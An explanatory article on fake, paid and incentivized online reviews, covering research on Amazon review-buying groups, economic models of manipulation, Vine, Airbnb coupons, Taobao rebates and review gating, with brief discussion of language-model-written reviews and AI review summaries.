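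Amazon accidentally created a control group in mid-March 2020, when it deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual and without the usual delay. Sellers who had started recruiting reviewers around that time lost their new reviews almost at once. The researchers used the 78 products whose first recruiting post fell within about two weeks of March 15 as the control group and compared them with the 1,412 products that had recruited at other times. Matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews left 48 control products and 987 others.

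The comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how each group's sales changed after recruiting began and takes the gap between the two changes as the effect of the reviews. It uses Amazon's sales rank to measure sales. The best seller in a category is number 1, so a lower number means more sales.

In the control group, the rank number rose by 22 percent after the first post, so sales kept falling. For products with fake reviews, the rank number ended 31 percent lower than it would have with the same rise, a net fall of about 16 percent (1.22 × 0.69 = 0.84). Fake reviews therefore turned a decline in sales into a rise. The percentage change in units sold may be larger or smaller than the change in rank.

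The paid reviewers' own orders count as sales, but they should largely cancel out because sellers in the control group had also recruited reviewers who placed orders. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short overview of the same work by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, lists the method's other conditions. Amazon must not have singled out particular products, the purge must have kept new reviews from accumulating, both groups must have advertised and priced alike, and their sales must have been moving in parallel before the purge.

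The data broadly meet these conditions. Deletions during the purge were concentrated among certain reviewers rather than certain products. The total number of reviews grew about 10 percent more in the main group than in the control group, and prices, coupons and advertising changed about equally in both. The researchers repeated the analysis with made-up purge dates and found no effect.

The control group is the study's weak point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The group has only 48 products, and their campaigns all began as the Covid-19 pandemic was changing what people bought. The method accounts for changes that affected all products in the same week, but not for a sudden drop in demand that happened to hit the control products harder.

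### Do better or worse sellers cheat more?

Fake reviews that increase sales harm shoppers only if they lead to worse purchases. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) shows that they don't always do so, using a model in which each firm knows its own quality and decides how much to spend on anonymous praise. Manipulation makes the forum more informative if better firms buy more praise than worse ones, and less informative if worse firms buy more.

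For example, suppose two products deserve 4.4 and 4.0 stars, and chance can move either rating by a few tenths. If false praise adds 0.3 stars to the better product and 0.1 to the worse one, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.6 stars, and chance is less likely to hide it. If it adds 0.1 to the better product and 0.3 to the worse one, the gap shrinks to 0.2. Shoppers who know how sellers behave can allow for the inflation, but they still need a gap too large to be explained by chance.

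Which case applies depends on who gains more from an extra fake review after paying for it. Write *π*(*q*, *e*) for the profit of a seller of quality *q* who adds an amount *e* of false praise. Better sellers cheat more if

∂²*π*/∂*q*∂*e* > 0,

which means that the profit from a little more false praise rises with quality. This could happen if sales climb more and more steeply as a rating approaches five stars. He and colleagues consider that plausible on Amazon, where ratings affect a product's place in the search results. A good new product may also need only a few early reviews before satisfied customers supply the rest, so its seller could treat fakes as a form of advertising.

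Even so, Dellarocas did not recommend manipulation. When honest reviews are precise enough, all the firms would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. They keep paying because they are stuck in the same way as the hotels in the later model.

In *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, Mayzlin (2006) concluded that the firm with the worse product spends more on promoting it through anonymous messages. In her model, two firms sell competing products at the same price, and a shopper reads one anonymous message picked at random. Informed customers praise the better product without being paid, so its seller gains little from adding more praise, while the worse product gets only the praise its seller pays for.

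Suppose shoppers post ten honest messages praising the better of two products, its maker posts four more, and the maker of the worse product posts eight praising its own. A shopper who reads one message at random has a 14 in 22 chance, or 64 percent, of seeing praise for the better product. Without the firms' messages, the chance would be 100 percent. Online praise is still worth following, but it is much less useful.

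He and colleagues looked at what real customers wrote after sellers stopped buying Amazon reviews, to find out which kind of seller had bought them. The share of one-star reviews rose by roughly 70 percent. The average new rating fell from 4.4 stars at the end of the campaigns to 4.1 eight weeks later. Among products listed for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings were one star after two months. This is evidence against the idea that sellers of good new products were using fake reviews to get started.

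Some of the rise in the share of one-star reviews after a campaign occurs because fake five-star reviews no longer dilute the honest ones. If 40 percent of a product's reviews during the campaign are fake, and 8 percent of all its reviews give one star, then the one-star share of the honest reviews is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13 percent. When the fakes stop, the one-star share rises by two thirds even if customers are no less satisfied than before.

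Comparing these ratings with those from before the campaigns avoids this problem. New ratings averaged about 4.3 stars then, so the later average of 4.1 is a real decline unless earlier, unobserved fakes had inflated the 4.3. Customers may have been disappointed because the product was bad or because the fakes had led them to expect too much. Either way, some had probably paid too much or missed a better alternative.

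The researchers also trained software to tell one-star reviews written after the campaigns from those written before. The version they describe in detail was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The later reviews used more words about failure and wasted money, such as "broke" and "stop work", while the earlier ones were more often about features of particular products. This is modest evidence, because 61 percent accuracy means the two groups of reviews overlapped a great deal.

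This evidence is consistent with Dellarocas's model, which covers both cases, and suggests that Amazon is closer to the harmful one. The cost formula may explain why: if worse products are cheaper to make, their higher margins give their sellers more to gain from cheating.

Hu, Liu and Sambamurthy (2010), in *Fraud detection in online consumer reviews*, looked for review manipulation by publishers, vendors and writers at Amazon and Barnes & Noble. They found that manipulation seemed to decrease steadily as a product's true quality rose, which would make it most common among low-quality products, where it is harmful.

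The evidence that the sellers in the Facebook groups misled their customers is stronger than the evidence that they were among the worst sellers on Amazon. After the campaigns, their products' new ratings averaged 4.1 stars, slightly below the 4.2 displayed by competing products, although the two averages were measured differently.

### What shoppers lose

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, ran an experiment on how fake reviews can harm shoppers. They asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to shop on a website resembling Amazon. Each participant chose among headphones, dash-cams and cordless vacuum cleaners, then picked one of five equally priced products of that type. Participants had a chance of receiving their pick, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

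The British consumer organization Which?, which funded the study, had tested all the products. In each category it had rated one a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three mediocre. Participants did not see these verdicts. The researchers divided them at random into six groups:

- The control group saw accurate star ratings and informative reviews.
- A second group saw an inflated star rating for the Don't Buy product.
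- A third group also saw glowing fake reviews of it.
- A fourth group saw clumsier fakes, some of which admitted that the writer had been paid.
- A fifth group saw the inflated rating, the glowing reviews and an endorsement of the product by the website.
- A sixth group saw the same page as the fifth, with a warning about fake reviews and tips for spotting them.

The inflated rating alone made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose the Don't Buy product, an increase of 55 percent. The glowing reviews added about 6 more points. Together they raised the share choosing it from roughly one in ten to more than one in five. The glowing reviews also cut the share choosing the Best Buy by 3.6 points. Clumsy fakes worked about as well as polished ones, perhaps because fewer of the people shown the clumsy ones said they had read the reviews.

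To estimate what these mistakes cost, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people full and accurate information about the products and asked how much they would pay for each. The price was drawn at random afterwards, so participants did best by stating their true value. If someone values the Best Buy headphones at $30 and the Don't Buy pair at $10, being misled into choosing the second pair costs that person $20. On average, the inflated rating and glowing reviews together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent.

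People who distrusted reviews lost about 8 cents, compared with 13 cents for those who trusted them. Frequent online shoppers lost more than occasional ones. The warning reduced the loss by 44 percent.

The experiment cannot settle the dispute between the two theories, because the researchers decided in advance to give the fake reviews to the worst product. It shows what happens when the worst seller cheats and every shopper sees the result. On Amazon, many searches return no such product, prices differ, and shoppers can leave without buying.

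Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated the loss in the actual market. They combined data on about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought reviews through Facebook with a survey of what shoppers believe about fake reviews. They used both to build a model of demand and calculate how purchases and prices would change if the fake reviews disappeared.

Their model separates the effect of misinformation, which leads shoppers to overrated products, from that of mistrust, which leads them to give less weight to all ratings, including honest ones. Mistrustful shoppers sometimes pass over a good product, but they also bring prices down, because sellers can no longer charge as much extra for an excellent rating. The researchers found that lower prices largely make up for these mistakes, and that most of the harm comes from misinformation.

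In a 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues estimated the net loss at about 24 cents, or 1 percent of the median purchase price. The median product with fake reviews could charge 23 cents more because of them, while the median honest product had to charge 6 cents less. This average loss is much smaller than the 12 percent in the experiment, but it covers the whole market, including shoppers who never see a fake review and others who gain from lower prices.

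According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, fake reviews raised unit sales of the products whose sellers bought them by an average of 27.2 percent and cut honest competitors' sales by 4.4 percent. Surveyed shoppers knew that fakes were common but were bad at telling which products had them. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, a poor sign of fakes, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, a better one.

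### Amazon's incentives

Whether Amazon gains or loses from fake reviews is less clear. In the 2024 draft, Amazon would have lost a little revenue if both fake reviews and shoppers' mistrust of ratings were eliminated. According to the 2025 version, fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but Amazon still has limited incentive to police them. Quietly deleting fakes is the costliest policy in the short run, because it reduces the inflated sales on which Amazon earns a commission without convincing shoppers that ratings are more reliable.

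Amazon said it spent over $500 million and employed more than 8,000 people in 2019 to reduce fraud and abuse of all kinds. But the Facebook groups in the study were active during and after that year, and the trade in paid reviews has continued since.

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project published in October, describes sellers still using Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialized websites also sell reviews, some written by people and others posted by bots, and brokers have changed their methods as detection has improved. Canada's Competition Bureau has made no finding against Amazon but is investigating how the company presents reviews and ratings in its marketing, including whether it has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up.

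Osborne wants regulators to make platforms punish sellers more harshly, including through bans, public warnings and lower positions in search results. Lower positions would take away the advantage that He and colleagues found sellers kept after buying reviews. Osborne also argues that consumer education campaigns do little against fake reviews. The British experiment is somewhat more encouraging, but its warning appeared at the top of the page while people were choosing, and more than half of the loss from fake reviews remained.

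### Machine-written reviews and how to detect them

Amazon's software was more likely to catch reviews by bots or by low-paid foreign workers with limited English, He and colleagues noted. That was one reason to recruit ordinary American shoppers. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have removed the language problem because they can write fluent, detailed praise for any product in seconds.

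Cheap text lowers the cost of a fake review less on Amazon than on sites where anyone can post. The fake review in the earlier example cost $19.40, none of which was a separate fee for writing. A seller who wants the verified label still has to pay for the product and needs a real order from an account with a believable history. On a site where someone charges $5 to write and post a review, the writing is a much larger part of the cost.

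Better-written fake reviews may not fool many more shoppers. In the British experiment, clumsy fakes did about as much damage as good ones. In the survey by Gandhi and colleagues, people thought they could recognize fakes by their wording, but reading the reviews did not make them more accurate.

Well-written fake reviews are more likely to fool software that looks for suspicious wording than methods that examine who wrote the reviews. Someone who earns free products by reviewing them tends to work for many sellers, which leaves a trail of purchases and ratings regardless of how the reviews are worded. UCLA Anderson Review cites a test that targeted reviewers this way and was 93 percent accurate, with less effort than analyzing the reviews themselves. Amazon's deletions in its March 2020 purge were concentrated on individual reviewers, which suggests that the company was already using this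 kind of information.

AI can also make fake reviews more influential after they are posted. Since August 2023, Amazon has shown AI-written summaries of customer reviews on its product pages. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) explains that the software first finds the themes reviewers mention most often, then determines whether the reviews that mention each theme are positive or negative. A small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the common themes has little or no effect on the summary.

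Summarizing reviews by their common themes favors fake ones. A customer who has used a vacuum cleaner for a month may write about a particular carpet or a broken latch, while a paid reviewer who never opened the box praises its suction and battery life, as other paid reviewers do. Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews mention more of the common themes than authentic ones do. Products likely to have fake reviews also received more positive summaries than other products with the same average rating.

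After Amazon introduced summaries of customer reviews, the sales ranks of products with poor grades on RateBud, a site that rates the credibility of reviews, improved by about 20 percent on average. The ranks of products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews, worsened by about 10 percent. The summaries may not be the only cause, because products sold by Amazon could have been losing sales to outside sellers for other reasons. Even if the number of fake reviews stayed the same, the summaries could give them more weight than a plain average of star ratings, which counts every review equally.

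## Free products and discounts in exchange for reviews

The sellers in the Facebook groups paid in secret and only for five stars. Other sellers reward reviewers openly and leave them free, at least in principle, to say what they think. Researchers call these reviews "incentivized." Sellers' reason for offering rewards is understandable, since a new product without reviews sells poorly and a product that sells poorly gets few reviews. Rewards can also prompt reviews from customers who would not otherwise have written one. Their effect on the rating's accuracy depends largely on who chooses the reviewers and what reviewers must do to get another reward.

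### Amazon before and after October 2016

Amazon had always prohibited payment for reviews, but it made an exception for free or discounted products if the reviewer disclosed the gift. Fortune (March 2016) described manufacturers giving products away so that new listings would have reviews from the start.

Some websites matched sellers with reviewers. My Money Blog's *Snagshout* explains how most of them worked. A shopper received a code that cut the price of a $20 product to $1 or $2, and agreed to use the product and write an honest review that mentioned the discount. The shopper could not claim another discount until the review was live on Amazon, but officially any star rating qualified.

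In September 2016 ReviewMeta, a research group that analyzes Amazon reviews, compared reviews that mentioned a free or discounted product with those that didn't, more than seven million in all. According to EcommerceBytes' *Compensated Amazon Reviewers Can’t Help Bias* (2016), the first group averaged 4.74 stars and the second 4.36. Amazon's ratings lie so close together that ReviewMeta equated this 0.38-star gap with a move from the 54th percentile of products to the 94th. CTV News reported that reviewers who had received a free or discounted product were also 12 times less likely to give one star.

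A product would climb that far only if all its reviews came from people given free samples. A product with 40 ordinary reviews averaging 4.36 stars and 20 free-product reviews averaging 4.74 would have a simple average of 4.49. Sellers may also have given away mainly their best products, which would produce a gap even if reviewers were unbiased. ReviewMeta still found a gap of 0.36 stars after allowing for this, according to The Next Web (2016). Among 807 products with at least ten reviews of each kind, 87 percent had higher ratings from the rewarded reviewers. That figure is a share of products, although The Next Web took it to mean that almost nine in ten reviewers were too generous.

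Amazon told The Next Web that it was working on the problem. About two weeks later, on October 3, it banned incentivized reviews except through its own program, Vine. In the announcement, Amazon vice president Chee Chew stressed that Amazon does not reward Vine reviewers for positive ratings (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Chew also described incentivized reviews as a tiny fraction of the total, and as helpful to new products "when done carefully". The ban did not cover the old custom of sending out advance copies of books.

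Amazon later deleted many existing reviews. ReviewMeta examined about 65 million reviews after the ban and found that more than 500,000 had disappeared. Digital Trends reports that the deleted reviews averaged 4.75 stars and that 71 percent of them were incentivized.

Amazon's *Community Guidelines* now forbid customers from writing, changing or removing a review in exchange for a refund, discount, gift card or free product. Publishers can still give away books but cannot require a review in return. The ban ended the open exchange of products for reviews, but sellers were offering secret refunds on Facebook three years after it took effect.

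### Why a gift without conditions can raise a rating

A conditional incentive is a reward given only for reviews that express a particular sentiment, usually praise. US regulators treat it more severely than a reward for any review, but a reward for any review can also inflate ratings. People who have just received a free blender may feel grateful and hesitate to give it two stars. If they hope to receive more free products, they have another reason to review it favorably, because sellers can read their reviews.

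Sellers can also choose generous reviewers. Park, Shin and Xie (2023), in *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews*, interviewed people who regularly reviewed free products on Amazon and learned that firms approached reviewers whose earlier reviews suggested that the next one would be positive and informative. This raises ratings even if every review is sincere. Suppose half of all customers give five stars to any toaster that works, and the other half give four. A seller who sends toasters only to the first half gets an average of 5 instead of 4.5.

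Park and colleagues measured the result using 654,463 reviews of 5,273 products, collected just before the ban. More than a third of the reviews disclosed a gift, because the researchers had picked products that Amazon's top-ranked reviewers had received as gifts. The disclosed reviews averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 4.08 for reviews carrying Amazon's verified-purchase label. The gap fell to 0.48 stars when the researchers compared reviews of the same product and controlled for timing and reviewer experience.

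Among 620 top-ranked reviewers who had written both kinds of review, the same person gave 0.17 stars more, on average, when the product was a gift. So gifts seem to change what people write, but a large part of the 0.48-star difference may come from who receives them. This split is rough, because the 620 were unusually active and most people in the larger sample had written a single review.

Park and colleagues compared Amazon reviews of 105 appliances and electronic products with quality scores from Consumer Reports, a US organization that tests products, and found that gifts to reviewers inflated ratings more for lower-quality products. One likely reason is that a product that already deserves nearly five stars can't be rated much higher. A free-product campaign therefore narrows the visible gap between good and bad products.

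### Vine

Vine, which Amazon started in 2007, also gives products away, but Amazon selects the reviewers rather than leaving that to the seller. It invites customers whose past reviews it considers insightful and calls them Vine Voices. They choose from the products that sellers have enrolled.

Amazon's current US terms let a seller enroll a product with fewer than 30 reviews and offer up to 30 units of it. Enrollment is free for one or two units, $75 for 3 to 10 and $200 for 11 to 30. A seller owes nothing if no Vine review appears within 90 days. SellerSprite's *Amazon Vine Program for Sellers* (2026), a guide from a company that serves Amazon merchants, listed the same fees in August. The seller must keep the product in Amazon's warehouses so Amazon can ship it without revealing the reviewer's name and address.

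Amazon's Vine terms for sellers, last updated in January 2020, forbid sellers to contact or try to influence Vine Voices, the reviewers who receive free products (Amazon, 2020). Amazon does not guarantee the number or tone of the reviews, and it will not remove a negative review that follows its guidelines. Each review is labeled "Vine Customer Review of Free Product", and the reviewers owe income tax on what they receive.

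An honest review through Vine costs a seller about as much as a secretly refunded one. For the earlier $25 product, which costs $15 to make, a seller would spend $450 on thirty units and $200 on the enrollment fee. If every recipient posts, each review costs about $21.70 before shipping fees, compared with $19.40 for a secretly refunded review. The refunded review is guaranteed to give five stars, which may help explain why sellers still buy such reviews.

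Vine stops sellers from picking generous reviewers. Reviewers also can't hope for more gifts from a grateful seller, because the seller never learns who wrote which review. They still depend on Amazon for future products, but Amazon tells them that staying in the program requires honest reviews, and Amazon gains little from flattering one brand over its competitors. Reviewers can still feel grateful for a free product, and since they pick their own products, they may lean toward things they expect to like. Amazon says it does not verify whether they use the products.

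Gratitude for a free product seems to do little to raise ratings on its own. Park and colleagues compared Vine reviews with verified purchase reviews for 432 appliances and electronic products. Vine ratings were 0.035 stars lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no more inflated for bad products than for good ones. This suggests that the seller's influence was the main cause of inflation in the older free-product reviews. But Vine reviewers may also be more critical than ordinary shoppers, which could hide some of the effect of gratitude. Sellers probably also paid secretly for some of the verified reviews, so Vine ratings that match them may still be slightly too high.

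### Whether disclosure corrects the rating

The US Federal Trade Commission recommends that reviewers disclose gifts conspicuously. Disclosure could work by making reviewers more careful about appearing biased or by leading readers to give those reviews less weight.

Disclosure did not prevent inflated ratings on Amazon, where the reviews that ran 0.48 stars high were all disclosed. Park and colleagues suggest that disclosure may even backfire. Admitting to a gift can relieve a reviewer's guilt about being too kind, and a reviewer who expects readers to take the praise less seriously may exaggerate to compensate.

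The researchers used the slow pace of Amazon's deletions to test whether readers discounted the praise. In March 2017, 35 percent of the disclosed reviews in their data were still on the site, so some products had lost some or all of these reviews while others had lost none. The researchers compared how the two groups' sales ranks changed between the six months before the ban and the six months after it. If readers had fully discounted the disclosed praise, removing it should not have affected sales.

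The sales rank number of products that had lost reviews rose by 9.1 percent relative to the others, meaning they sold less. Sales might have fallen because the products had fewer reviews, so the researchers split this group by how much the deletions had lowered the average rating. Products with the larger drop in rating also lost more sales. One-star reviews from verified buyers fell by about 4 percent after the deletions, even after the researchers accounted for lower sales, apparently because some of the earlier buyers had trusted the disclosed praise and regretted it.

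Amazon's British site banned incentivized reviews seven weeks after the American one, which made a second test possible. In those weeks, compared with the same products in Britain, American rank numbers rose by about 26 percent and one-star reviews fell by about 7 percent. Both tests found an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain because the estimates, 9 and 26 percent, are far apart.

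All the free-product reviews in this study were labeled, so the study doesn't show how much worse shoppers would have done without labels. The labels may have helped somewhat, but the disclosure was only a sentence in the review's text, while the review's stars counted toward the product's overall rating. Fortune's reporter admitted to rarely looking past the average rating and the number of reviews before buying. Shoppers who look only at those two numbers don't see the disclosure, so they don't know to discount the rating.

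### Airbnb's coupons

Airbnb, the home-rental site, tried paying for reviews itself. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analyzed an experiment that ran from April 2014 to May 2016. It covered about 655,000 listings that had received a booking but no review. If the guest had not posted a review within eight or nine days of leaving, Airbnb sent an email. The email was an ordinary reminder for a random half of the listings, while for the rest it also offered a $25 Airbnb coupon for a review of any kind.

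The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.2 to 37.1 percent and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. The lower average includes reviews from guests who would have posted without a coupon, but the extra reviews can be separated out using the table of results. Per 100 stays, the coupon added 6.28 five-star reviews, 4.64 four-star, 1.44 three-star, 0.31 two-star and 0.20 one-star. These extra reviews average about 4.28 stars, 0.2 stars below the average without a coupon.

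Guests who responded to the coupon had given five stars about as often as others on earlier trips, so they were not harsher judges in general. They had taken shorter and cheaper trips, as one might expect of people motivated by $25. The simplest explanation for their lower ratings is that guests with middling stays had been less likely to leave a review unprompted. The coupon would then have led some of them to write one, making the rating more representative of the people who had stayed.

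Hosts and Airbnb gained little from the incentivized reviews. Over the next 120 days, an extra review brought a listing about 9 percent more bookings, but for shorter stays. The increase in total nights and revenue was too small to distinguish from zero, and Fradkin and Holtz ruled out a gain of more than 8 percent in nights.

One reason is that most of the listings soon got reviews without the coupon. By August 2016, 73 percent of the listings in the reminder group had at least one review, compared with 78 percent in the coupon group, and the median wait for the first review differed by only six days. Airbnb also showed no star rating until a listing had three reviews, and then rounded the average to the nearest half star, so a single four-star review among three or more would often leave the displayed rating unchanged. Popular apartments also have few empty nights left to sell.

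Later guests seem to have made slightly worse choices. People who stayed at listings in the coupon group averaged 5.51 further nights booked on Airbnb over the next 360 days, compared with 5.59 for the reminder group. They also gave the listings slightly lower ratings, although some of those ratings came from guests who had been offered a coupon themselves.

The coupons produced more reviews and a more honest average, yet led to worse choices. Fradkin and Holtz's explanation is that a paid rating with a given number of stars was more inflated than an unpaid one. A lukewarm guest may click five stars just to finish the form, and would have written nothing without the coupon. After a five-star first rating, the next rating was about 0.02 stars lower in the coupon group than in the reminder group. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the listings that received five stars in each group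 are no longer randomly assigned. All of the harm to later guests is small, and the study's firmest result is that the coupons, which cost Airbnb roughly $250,000 by the researchers' best guess, did not pay off.

### Taobao's rebates

Airbnb itself paid for reviews of both good and bad hosts. But if sellers choose whether to pay for honest reviews, shoppers can learn something from that choice, because only sellers who expect good reviews should want more of them.

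Suppose that a share *q* of a seller's customers are satisfied, that a good review adds *g* to later profits, that a bad one subtracts *l*, and that the seller pays a rebate *r* for either. One more review is worth *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l* − *r* on average, which is positive only if

*q* > (*l* + *r*) ÷ (*g* + *l*).

If a good review is worth 2 yuan, a bad one costs 8 and the rebate is 1 yuan, the seller profits from offering the rebate only if more than 90 percent of customers are satisfied. A seller who satisfies 95 percent gains half a yuan per review, and one who satisfies 80 percent loses a yuan. Economists call an action that is profitable only for good sellers a signal of quality.

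In March 2012, Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, began letting sellers promise cash or a coupon for feedback on a particular item. The seller had to deposit the money with Taobao in advance. Taobao used software to decide whether a comment was informative, based on its length and whether it mentioned the product's main features. Taobao paid the buyer for an informative comment even if it was negative. The typical cash rebate was 1 yuan, about 16 US cents.

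In *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (2016), Li, Tadelis and Zhou studied nearly seven million transactions by 12,857 sellers of phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans between September 2012 and February 2013. About 61 percent of the sellers used the rebate at least once. Lingfang Li had proposed the rebate to Alibaba's research arm a few months before it launched.

Better sellers were more likely to offer rebates. Each additional percentage point in a seller's share of positive ratings raised the odds of offering a rebate by about 4 percent. The researchers got nearly the same result with the previous month's ratings, so the rebates are unlikely to have caused the higher ratings. But individual sellers became less likely to offer rebates after they had built stronger reputations, which makes sense if rebates are a substitute for reputation.

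Items sold almost 30 percent more in months when the seller offered a rebate for reviews. Li and colleagues estimate that a price cut of about 9 percent would have had the same effect, and the rebates were worth far less than that on most items. Ratings without a comment also rose 14 percent, although they could not earn a rebate. Some buyers therefore seem to have ignored the money and taken the offer as a sign of a good seller. Because the study compares sales of the same item from the same seller in different months, lasting differences between sellers cannot explain the rise. But sellers chose when to offer rebates, and some may have improved their photos or promoted the item at the same time.

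The share of positive ratings fell by less than a fifth of a percentage point, while comments became longer. This is weaker evidence against buyers rating out of gratitude than it appears, because about 99 percent of ratings were already positive. Taobao automatically gave a positive rating when a buyer left none.

Cabral and Li (2012) ran field experiments on eBay in which a seller promised a similar rebate for any feedback, and buyers responded with more frequent and more favorable feedback. Li and colleagues point out that nobody on eBay guaranteed the payment. Buyers might reasonably have feared that they would lose the rebate if they complained, whereas on Taobao the seller no longer controlled the money.

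### When payment distorts ratings

The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chose the reviewers | Who controlled the reward | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free products on Amazon before the ban | Seller | Seller | 0.48 stars higher than verified reviews |
| Vine | Amazon | Amazon | No clear difference |
| eBay rebates | Open to any buyer | Seller | More favorable |
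| Taobao rebates | Open to any buyer | Taobao | Almost none |
| Airbnb coupons | Open to guests who had not yet reviewed | Airbnb | Average fell by 0.07 stars |

Sellers paid for the reward in every case except Airbnb's, so seller funding alone does not inflate ratings. Ratings rose where the seller could decide who got the reward, or where reviewers had reason to think the seller could. Taking that decision away from the seller appears to prevent inflated ratings better than telling readers about the gift.

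Removing the seller's influence prevents one distortion, but rewards make a rating more representative only if they reach people who would not otherwise have posted a review. Airbnb's coupons did this because they went to guests who had gone a week without posting one. Vine adds the opinions of a small invited group, but it does not make the ordinary buyers who post reviews any more typical of buyers overall.

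The design of an incentive could determine whether it raises or lowers ratings. The guests who responded to Airbnb's coupon rated their stays 4.28 on average. If hosts had chosen and rewarded them, and their ratings had been inflated by the same 0.48 stars as on Amazon, they would have averaged 4.76. As a rough estimate, the overall rating would then have risen from 4.48 to 4.58 instead of falling to 4.41, with the same number of new reviews.

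Even with a neutral reward, some of the customers whose opinions matter most don't leave reviews. When Airbnb offered guests the coupon, 63 percent still posted nothing, and guests who had complained to the company about their stay were less likely to review it.

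## Asking only happy customers, and hiding the unhappy ones

Some unhappy Airbnb guests stayed silent on their own, but businesses that practice review gating make such silence more likely by asking only happy customers for reviews. This can raise a rating by more than half a star without payments or false reviews.

### How a review gate works

A dental practice that gates its reviews might use software that texts patients a few hours after an appointment to ask how it went, on a scale of one to five stars. The rating determines which of two follow-ups a patient gets, and the patient isn't told about the other. A patient who taps four or five gets a link to the practice's Google page and a request to post a review there. A patient who taps three or fewer gets a private form asking what went wrong, and the answer goes to the office manager.

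ReviewTrackers' *What Businesses Need to Know About Google’s Review Policy*, a guide from a company that sells review software, calls gating common. It describes the aim as asking likely promoters for reviews while setting aside unhappy customers for follow-up, so that their experiences don't turn into negative reviews. Gating can also be done without software, as when a waiter mentions Yelp only to tables that seem cheerful. Either way, the average rating misleads even if every review is honest.

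### What a gate does to the average

Suppose a shop has 1,000 buyers. Half would give it 5 stars, 20 percent 4, 10 percent 3, 5 percent 2 and 15 percent 1, for an average of 3.85. One buyer in ten posts a review when asked. The table shows what happens in three cases: the shop asks everyone, it asks only the buyers who would give 4 or 5 stars, or it asks only those buyers but 2 percent of the unhappy ones post anyway.

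| Stars | Buyers | Reviews if the shop asks everyone | Reviews if it asks only happy buyers | The same, plus unprompted reviews from unhappy buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 150 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 76 |
| Average | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.71 | 4.49 |

The gate raises the shop's rating from 3.85 to 4.71, and the six unhappy buyers who post anyway lower it to 4.49. Either way, a site that rounds to the nearest half star shows 4.5 stars instead of 4, and the shop's only loss is about a quarter of its reviews.

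More generally, let *p* be the share of customers who are happy, *a* the average rating they would give and *b* the average from everyone else. If an unhappy customer is *k* times as likely to post as a happy one, the rating is

[*pa* + *k*(1 − *p*)*b*] ÷ [*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)].

In the example, *p* is 0.7, *a* is 4.71 and *b* is 1.83. The formula gives the true average when *k* is 1, and gating lowers *k*, to 0.2 in the last column of the table. The complaint form may lower it further, because some people who have already complained to the manager won't bother to post a public review. If the form halved the number of unprompted reviews, the rating would be 4.60. The rating would equal the true average only if unhappy buyers posted uninvited as often as happy ones do when asked.

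Gating also hides the difference between good and bad businesses. Suppose that at a worse shop, 20 percent of buyers would give 5 stars, 20 percent 4, 20 percent 3, 15 percent 2 and 25 percent 1. Its true average is 2.95, almost a full star below the first shop's. With a perfect gate it averages 4.5, and both shops display 4.5 stars. A gate that admits only ratings of 4 and 5 can't produce an average below 4, however bad the business is. Unprompted reviews restore part of the difference, since the worse shop has more unhappy buyers. If 2 percent of unhappy buyers post, the worse shop averages 3.90 and the better shop 4.49.

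### Repairing the complaint first

Defenders of gating usually argue that it lets a business fix a problem before a complaint becomes public. A patient with a loose crown needs an appointment more than a link to Google, and a dentist who hears about the crown that evening can fix it the next day. A review posted before the repair would then be out of date.

This is a good reason to ask customers privately how things went and to answer complaints quickly, but not to withhold the link from people who complain. The practice could send every patient both the form and the link. It could also fix the crown before asking for a review, as long as it also asks the patients it failed to help.

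Gating also weakens the incentive to fix problems. Suppose the first shop replaces faulty goods and so turns 100 of its 150 one-star buyers into four-star buyers. If it asks everyone for reviews, its rating rises from 3.85 to 4.15. With perfect gating, its rating falls from 4.71 to 4.63, because the newly satisfied buyers are now invited to post and their four-star reviews lower the average. If 2 percent of unhappy buyers post anyway, the rating rises only from 4.49 to 4.51. Its rating therefore no longer gives the shop a reason to replace the goods, though it may have other reasons, such as keeping its customers.

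Repairs also mainly help the person who complained. Someone deciding whether to buy from the shop would still want to know that 15 percent of buyers were unhappy enough to give it one star.

In some trades, unhappy customers may well be quicker to post, which would make a rating built on unprompted reviews unfairly low. If unhappy buyers in the example were twice as likely to post as happy ones, the shop would average only 3.38. A business could also cite this to defend a gate, but asking every customer would largely correct the problem, while a gate replaces a rating about half a star too low with one more than half a star too high.

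### What Google and Yelp allow

Google lets businesses ask for reviews but forbids them from asking only the customers likely to leave positive ones. Yelp tells businesses not to ask for reviews at all.

Google adopted its rule in spring 2018. Local Visibility System (2018), a consultant's blog about local search, quoted the wording: "Don’t discourage or prohibit negative reviews or selectively solicit positive reviews from customers." The blog said Google seldom enforced its review policies and raised the possibility that owners might break this one without realizing it. In August 2022 the sentence disappeared from the policy. When asked about the change, Google pointed to its rules on fake engagement, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Google Remove The Maps Review-Gating Policy?* (2022). Five weeks later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Review Guidelines Updated* (2022) reported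 that Google had added the ban to those rules.

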